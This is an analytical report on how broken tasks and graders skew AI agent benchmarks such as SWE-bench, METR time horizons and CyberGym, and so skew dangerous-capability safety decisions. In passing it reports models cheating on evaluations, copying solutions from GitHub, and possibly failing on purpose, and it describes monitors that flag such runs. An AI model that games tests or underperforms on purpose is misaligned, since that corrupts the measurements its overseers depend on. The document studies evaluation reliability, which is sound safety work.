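| OpenAI's engineers | 249 | 35% to 70% |
| OpenAI's agents and researcher | 200 | 32% to 73% |
| Highest estimate by a commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | about 175 | 31% to 74% |

Copied solutions could reduce the rise further. Scale AI's engineers found that one frontier model lost 114 of its passes when they blocked its access to GitHub. If the 80.3% score included as many copied passes, all on sound tasks, and the agent also passed all 249 broken tasks, it solved only 224 sound tasks without copying, and the rise would be from 35% to 46%. This estimate counts every doubtful pass against the later agent and none against the early one. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, passed 99.4% of the repaired benchmark's tasks without internet access,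 which is evidence against so small a rise.

There is therefore good evidence of a large improvement in eight months, but its exact size and the level reached are uncertain. Even before allowing for copying, a score of 80.3% on the published benchmark could mean that an agent solved anywhere from 70% to 100% of the sound tasks.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Much of the public evidence about the pace of progress comes from model cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a new model and list its scores. Dong and colleagues examined 57 cards for flagship models that seven companies released between 2024 and 2026. They counted an agent benchmark result as comparable with the previous flagship's only if both of the company's cards used the same benchmark, version, set of tasks and scaffold. On average, a third of the results met that standard.

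For the other two-thirds, the difference between the old and new scores also includes the effect of the changed test. Companies change benchmarks for other reasons too, and Dong and colleagues do not estimate how much faulty tasks contribute. But every correction creates this problem. The last flagship card to report SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026. Later that year, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which it had proposed as the successor.

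A company can restore the comparison by running its previous model on the new version. When METR changed its tasks, it did this for 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available to the public, and the oldest needed major changes to their scaffold. METR had run two of the 14 on the new tasks before their developers retired them. Evaluators who wait too long to correct a benchmark may therefore be unable to rescore older models.

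### Levels, rates and dates

Time horizons are the clearest example of how an estimated growth rate can be right even when the estimated levels are wrong. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people provided the times for the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

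A date depends on both the level and the rate. An error of a factor k in the level shifts the predicted date by log₂(k) doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the corrections to METR's estimates have these effects:

| Correction | Change in horizon | Shift in date |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | up to 20% lower | up to 6 weeks |
| Using only private tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% lower | 3 months |
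| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 times, either way | 5 months |
| Leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts | 6.3 times higher | 11 months |
| Counting those attempts as passes | at least 24 times higher | at least 20 months |

An error in the doubling rate adds to this, and its effect grows with the length of the forecast. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one, about a month of full-time work, takes 3.8 doublings, or 21 months at 165 days per doubling and 16 months at 131. Corrections to tasks and methods have usually moved predicted dates in the next few years by months. Only the treatment of cheating has moved them by much more than a year.

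Date forecasts have nevertheless done worst in practice. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in mid-January 2026 that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure in case progress was speeding up. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra, who now works at METR, considered the forecast much too conservative. The margin of error on METR's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it already included 24 hours. The tasks can only measure horizons reliably up to 16 hours, so they cannot show when, or whether, the forecast came true.

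A forecast can also miss its date because faulty tasks cap the benchmark's score. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. That month, a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the best score was only 75% and concluded that progress was well behind the scenario. A score of 85% requires passing 425 of the 500 tasks, but OpenAI's later audit left at most 418 sound ones, so an agent would have had to pass at least seven faulty tasks to reach it. If all 375 passes behind the 75% score were on sound tasks, the agent could have solved as much as 90% of them.

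Published scores had passed 85% by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9%, so the forecast was at most about seven months late. The commenter was right about the score, but faulty tasks, which mattered more as scores approached the ceiling, could account for some of the shortfall. The shortfall was therefore weak evidence that agents were improving more slowly than the scenario had assumed.

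## Dangerous capabilities missed because of broken tasks

AI developers and outside evaluators use agent tasks to judge whether a model could do serious harm by attacking computer systems, automating AI research, or keeping itself running without human support. Developers compare the model's score with a fixed threshold, so if a grader rejects correct work, the model can score below the threshold and the developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. This can happen even when the error lowers every model's score by the same proportion, which leaves the trend across models unchanged.

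### How a test score becomes a safety decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for each type of ability that OpenAI tracks:

- High means that a model significantly increases an existing risk, for example by automating a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model.
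- Critical means that a model creates a new kind of risk, for example by fully automating AI research. OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Nobody can test these thresholds directly, so OpenAI runs automated tests as stand-ins and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. A group of company leaders reviews the results. If the model stays below those scores, the group may conclude that it lacks the ability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for deeper study, such as attacks on the model by human experts.

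This procedure is more likely to catch inflated scores than deflated ones. An inflated score can prompt a second look, which may uncover cheating or a weak grader. A deflated score can end the inquiry, and then nobody has a reason to check whether the tasks were broken. The framework partly guards against this by telling reviewers to consider how sound the tests are and by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users might get out of the model.

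Measured ability affects which safeguards companies use. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much weaker at cyber tasks than the company's Mythos 5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber ability.

### Why OpenAI audits its coding benchmarks

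When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it was using SWE-bench to help assess "model autonomy", a model's ability to act on its own. Software engineering skill was a key part of the Medium risk level in that category. OpenAI found that some tasks were hard or impossible to solve and concluded that the benchmark systematically underestimated its models. Screening the tasks doubled GPT-4o's score, which affected a safety test as well as a product comparison.

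The 2025 framework dropped the Medium level and divided model autonomy into separate abilities, so SWE-bench lost that formal role. OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement now look more like research work. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI lists MLE-bench, PaperBench (which tests whether models can reproduce research papers), and a test based on its own pull requests. But OpenAI still considers coding progress important to its preparedness work. When it audited SWE-bench Pro, it judged about 30% of the tasks broken and warned that faulty tests can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments a developer makes that a system is safe enough to use.

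OpenAI's three posts about these audits are good evidence that a safety test was biased, but they do not show that a dangerous model went undetected. None of them names a model whose risk level changed after the correction.

### What each error costs

If a share a of a benchmark's tasks is unpassable, a model must pass T/(1 − a) of the remaining tasks to reach a threshold of T. With 20% of the tasks unpassable, a model must pass 75% of the rest to reach a threshold of 60%, and a model that passes 70% of the rest scores 56%. The bias is smaller if the evaluators base the threshold on the scores of skilled people or earlier models on the same tasks, because the faults lower those scores too.

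The costs of a wrong decision are also unequal. Let A be the cost of restricting a harmless model and M the cost of releasing a dangerous one without safeguards. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, safeguards are worth their cost when:

p > A/(A + M)

If missing a dangerous capability is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should act on any probability of that capability above 1/21, or about 5%. The 20 is only an illustration, because OpenAI publishes no such ratio, but its definition of severe harm implies that the harm from a miss must be large. Someone comparing two coding agents wants the most likely value of each score, but someone deciding on safeguards needs to know whether there is even a small chance that the true value is much higher.

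### METR's review of GPT-5's failed runs

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it read failed runs by hand to find out whether the model or the tasks had caused the failures. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. According to secondary accounts of that review, about 25% to 35% of the failures were spurious, and excluding the problem tasks raised the horizon by 18%, to 2 hours 41 minutes.

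In November 2025, METR repeated the review for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problem tasks. Some faulty tasks assumed that the agent had tools or permissions it lacked, and others had ambiguous instructions. Dropping the seven raised the new model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. It also raised GPT-5's by about 28%, which would take it to roughly 2 hours 55 minutes. This rise is larger than the one METR reported earlier for GPT-5, probably because the two reviews excluded different tasks.

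The 28% is better supported than the 25% to 35%, which rests on the secondary accounts because METR's November report gives no percentage of spurious failures for either model. The share of spurious failures alone is also a poor guide to the horizon, which depends heavily on whether the broken tasks are short or long.

METR had found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risk, either by automating AI research or through models that acquire resources and evade shutdown. In November, knowing the effect of the seven tasks, it stood by that finding and reached the same conclusion about the newer GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It noted that the rise for that model was small compared with the margin of error, which ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

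METR also pointed out that both models gained by the same proportion, so the comparison between them still held. But the shared error doesn't cancel out when a model is compared with a risk threshold, so the conclusion about risk depends on how far the models were from danger. METR projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and judged that even 20 hours would be too little for the catastrophic risks it was considering. A 28% correction would raise the projection to about 17 hours, still below 20.

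METR calls its review highly biased, since it examined only failures and so could only raise the estimate. The other possible cause of low scores was that GPT-5 had failed on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped show that this was unlikely. The automated review also caught many cases of cheating, which raises scores.

### Faulty tasks in cybersecurity tests

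Many cyber evaluations use capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must recover a hidden string of text. The grader only has to compare two strings, so the faults tend to be in the environment. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) excludes nine of the 100 challenges in InterCode-CTF. Seven need servers that no longer run, and two contain images that a text-only model can't read. An agent that solved 82 of the other 91 would score 82% on the full set and 90% on the cleaned one.

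The two image challenges are impossible only for some models, so an evaluator who keeps excluding them out of habit would miss part of what a newer model that reads images can do. *Cyber-Zero* also repaired two challenges in another benchmark, NYU CTF Bench, by restoring a missing network name and a missing configuration file. Several others remained broken because too little information was available to fix them.

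Infrastructure problems also shortened testing for a 2026 system card. Cybench has 40 challenges from four competitions, but Anthropic ran only 35 of them on Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 3* of an outside summary of the card. The model solved all 35. It would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed the other five, so the omission could not have hidden its strong performance. The omission would matter more for a middling model, since one that solved 20 of the 35 could score anywhere from 50% to 62.5% on all 40.

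The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly reports Pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that agent tests depend on a lot of software, so bugs can occur in many places. AISI staff read failed attempts at ten tasks, looking for bugs and for signs that the test had not brought out the model's full ability.

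Pass@k corrects for bad luck, but extra attempts don't help when a broken task is impossible to pass. Extra attempts also make a false pass more likely. If a weak grader accepts 5% of wrong attempts, a model that cannot do the task still has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Refusals can also make a capable model look weak. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists cases in which models declined a task, or stopped working on it without explanation, and the benchmark recorded a failure. Someone who got around the refusal could still use the model's ability, so OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses.

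The other condition is a missing tool. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests of two models on Cybench and InterCode. Removing the command-line tool sharply lowered one model's success rate and barely changed the other's. On InterCode, the models used 13 and 120 times as many tokens without the Python tool. Under a fixed token limit, an evaluator could easily mistake the extra token use for a lack of skill.

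### A test with errors in both directions

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks built from old security flaws in open-source programs. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the program's source code, and must produce an input that crashes the program. The attempt passes if the input crashes the flawed version but not a repaired one.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found that the materials for 338 tasks (22.4%) don't all concern the same flaw. In 205 of these, the repaired version still contains a flaw that fits the description, so a correct input can crash both the original and repaired versions and be scored as a failure. In another 110, the description and the repair concern a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report.

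They then ran the model GLM-5.3 on every task and judged which flaw each input had triggered. They compared crash reports automatically where these matched and used a language model for most of the rest:

| Grader's verdict | Intended flaw | Different flaw | Too little evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1,187 | 89 | 10 | 1,286 |
| Fail, both versions crashed | 20 | 124 | 5 | 149 |
| Fail, no crash or no answer | | | | 72 |

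The grader apparently accepted 89 inputs that triggered the wrong flaw and rejected 20 that triggered the right one. On balance, the published method overstates how well the model reproduces a given flaw, because 85.3% of attempts pass but only 78.8% both pass and trigger the intended flaw. Nobody has independently checked the judgements about which flaw each input triggered, so the split is approximate.

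Repairing a benchmark can lower a dangerous-capability score too. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), one of the benchmark's original graders checked a database log for a trace that did not prove success. After the maintainers blocked a type of request that had let attempts pass improperly, agents' success rates fell by 10%. A February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex still reported 90% on version 1.0, which predates these repairs. For a safety decision, an inflated score is a less serious mistake than one that is too low, but it is still a poor estimate of what the model can do.

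### Faulty tasks in AI research tests

The clearest cases of corrected runs that scored higher come from machine-learning tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. Buchanan and colleagues give pass rates before and after the repairs, averaged over all the agents they ran:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| mteb-retrieve | 15.0% | 41.7% |
| mteb-leaderboard | 28.3% | 36.7% |
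| gpt2-codegolf | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| hf-model-inference | 88.3% | 86.7% |

The caffe-cifar-10 build could run out of memory, so an evaluator using the original version to judge skill at AI research would have concluded that agents almost never complete the task, when they usually do. The average for the five tasks rose from 30% to 51%, with caffe-cifar-10 accounting for nearly two-thirds of the gain. Among the security tasks, crack-7z-hash rose from 75.0% to 86.7%, and filter-js-from-html, which no agent had passed before, rose to 6.7%. Both changes are small enough to be chance.

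Terminal-Bench is a general benchmark and is not part of any company's risk threshold, so these figures show how much one fault can hide, but not that it affected a safety decision. Safety benchmarks are not obviously more reliable. Wang and colleagues' auditor found major faults in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, although that category includes more than tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Putting an upper bound on a capability

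An evaluator who can't repair the tasks in time can ask whether the faults could change the decision. Suppose a model passes P of n tasks, and reviewers mark F of its failures as suspect because the task or the grader may be at fault. The upper bound is:

U = (P + F)/n

If U is below the threshold, the suspect failures cannot have hidden a crossing. Otherwise, the evaluator needs more work to rule one out.

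Take a test of 50 tasks with a threshold of 60%, or 30 passes. A model passes 24 tasks, which gives it 48%. Reviewers read its 26 failures:

| Suspect failures | Score with suspect tasks removed | Upper bound | Could the model be over 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 of 46, or 52% | 28 of 50, or 56% | No |
| 8 | 24 of 42, or 57% | 32 of 50, or 64% | Yes |

With eight suspect failures, removing the tasks leads to the opposite answer from counting them as passes. Removal assumes that the model would have passed the broken tasks about as often as the sound ones, while counting them as passes gives an upper bound by assuming it would have passed them all. Removal gives a better estimate of the model's ability, but it can give false reassurance when missing a dangerous capability would have serious consequences.

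The model is six passes short of the threshold, so the evaluator can repair the eight tasks, run the model on them again and see whether it passes at least six.

The bound accounts for faults in the tasks but not for chance in which tasks the test includes. A score of 56% on 50 tasks has a standard error of seven points, so even the "No" in the table holds only for these tasks. A cautious evaluator would want a larger gap or more tasks before extending that "No" to the ability in general.

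CyberGym shows that the bound also depends on what the evaluator wants to rule out. Suppose the threshold were 80%. GLM-5.3 passed and definitely or probably reproduced the intended flaw in 78.8% of tasks. Adding the 20 rejected inputs that seem correct and the 15 doubtful ones gives 81.1%, and 19 of those 35 would be enough to reach the threshold. But if the worry is that a model can find any flaw, every input that crashed the flawed program is relevant, which gives 95.2%. Even this wider count is weak evidence about real attacks, because crashing a program falls far short of taking control of it.

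METR applied a similar test to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and reviewers confirmed 14, which METR's main estimate counts as failures. When METR counted all successful cheating as legitimate and dropped the seven problem tasks, the time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with a range of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR considered even this higher estimate far from concerning.

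That figure could be higher, because METR dropped the seven tasks instead of counting them as passes. It also applies only to the current model, not to the projection. If the same near-doubling applied to the projected 13 hours 25 minutes, the result would be about 26 hours, above the 20 hours that METR had judged safe. This combines several pessimistic assumptions, since the projection was already a worst case, but it shows that an upper bound can stay below the safe limit for today's model and exceed it for the next one.

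### When an upper bound rules nothing out

The method fails when too many results are suspect. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is more than 270 hours if its cheating attempts count as successes. That bound is above any plausible threshold, so it cannot rule out dangerous capabilities, but it isn't good evidence of them either, because the model may have been unable to do those tasks honestly. METR had to rely on other evidence to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

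False alarms also cause harm. Under OpenAI's framework, a mistaken High finding can delay a release, and a mistaken Critical finding can halt development. In cybersecurity, restrictions also affect people who use the same abilities to defend their systems. If every model's upper bound is above the threshold, the test cannot help a developer decide which models need the strongest safeguards.

Evaluators can tighten the bound by being stricter about what counts as suspect. They could require a reviewer to name the fault and show that the agent's work met the written instructions. A run in which the agent chose the wrong approach and then hit a broken server would still count as a failure. When an agent cheated, the most useful evidence is a new attempt with the loophole closed, which shows whether the model can do the task honestly.

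Both remedies take time that outside evaluators may not have. METR first received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025. On November 12, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun the evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. With so little time, evaluators need to find and repair faulty tasks before the model arrives, for example by reading the previous model's failures.
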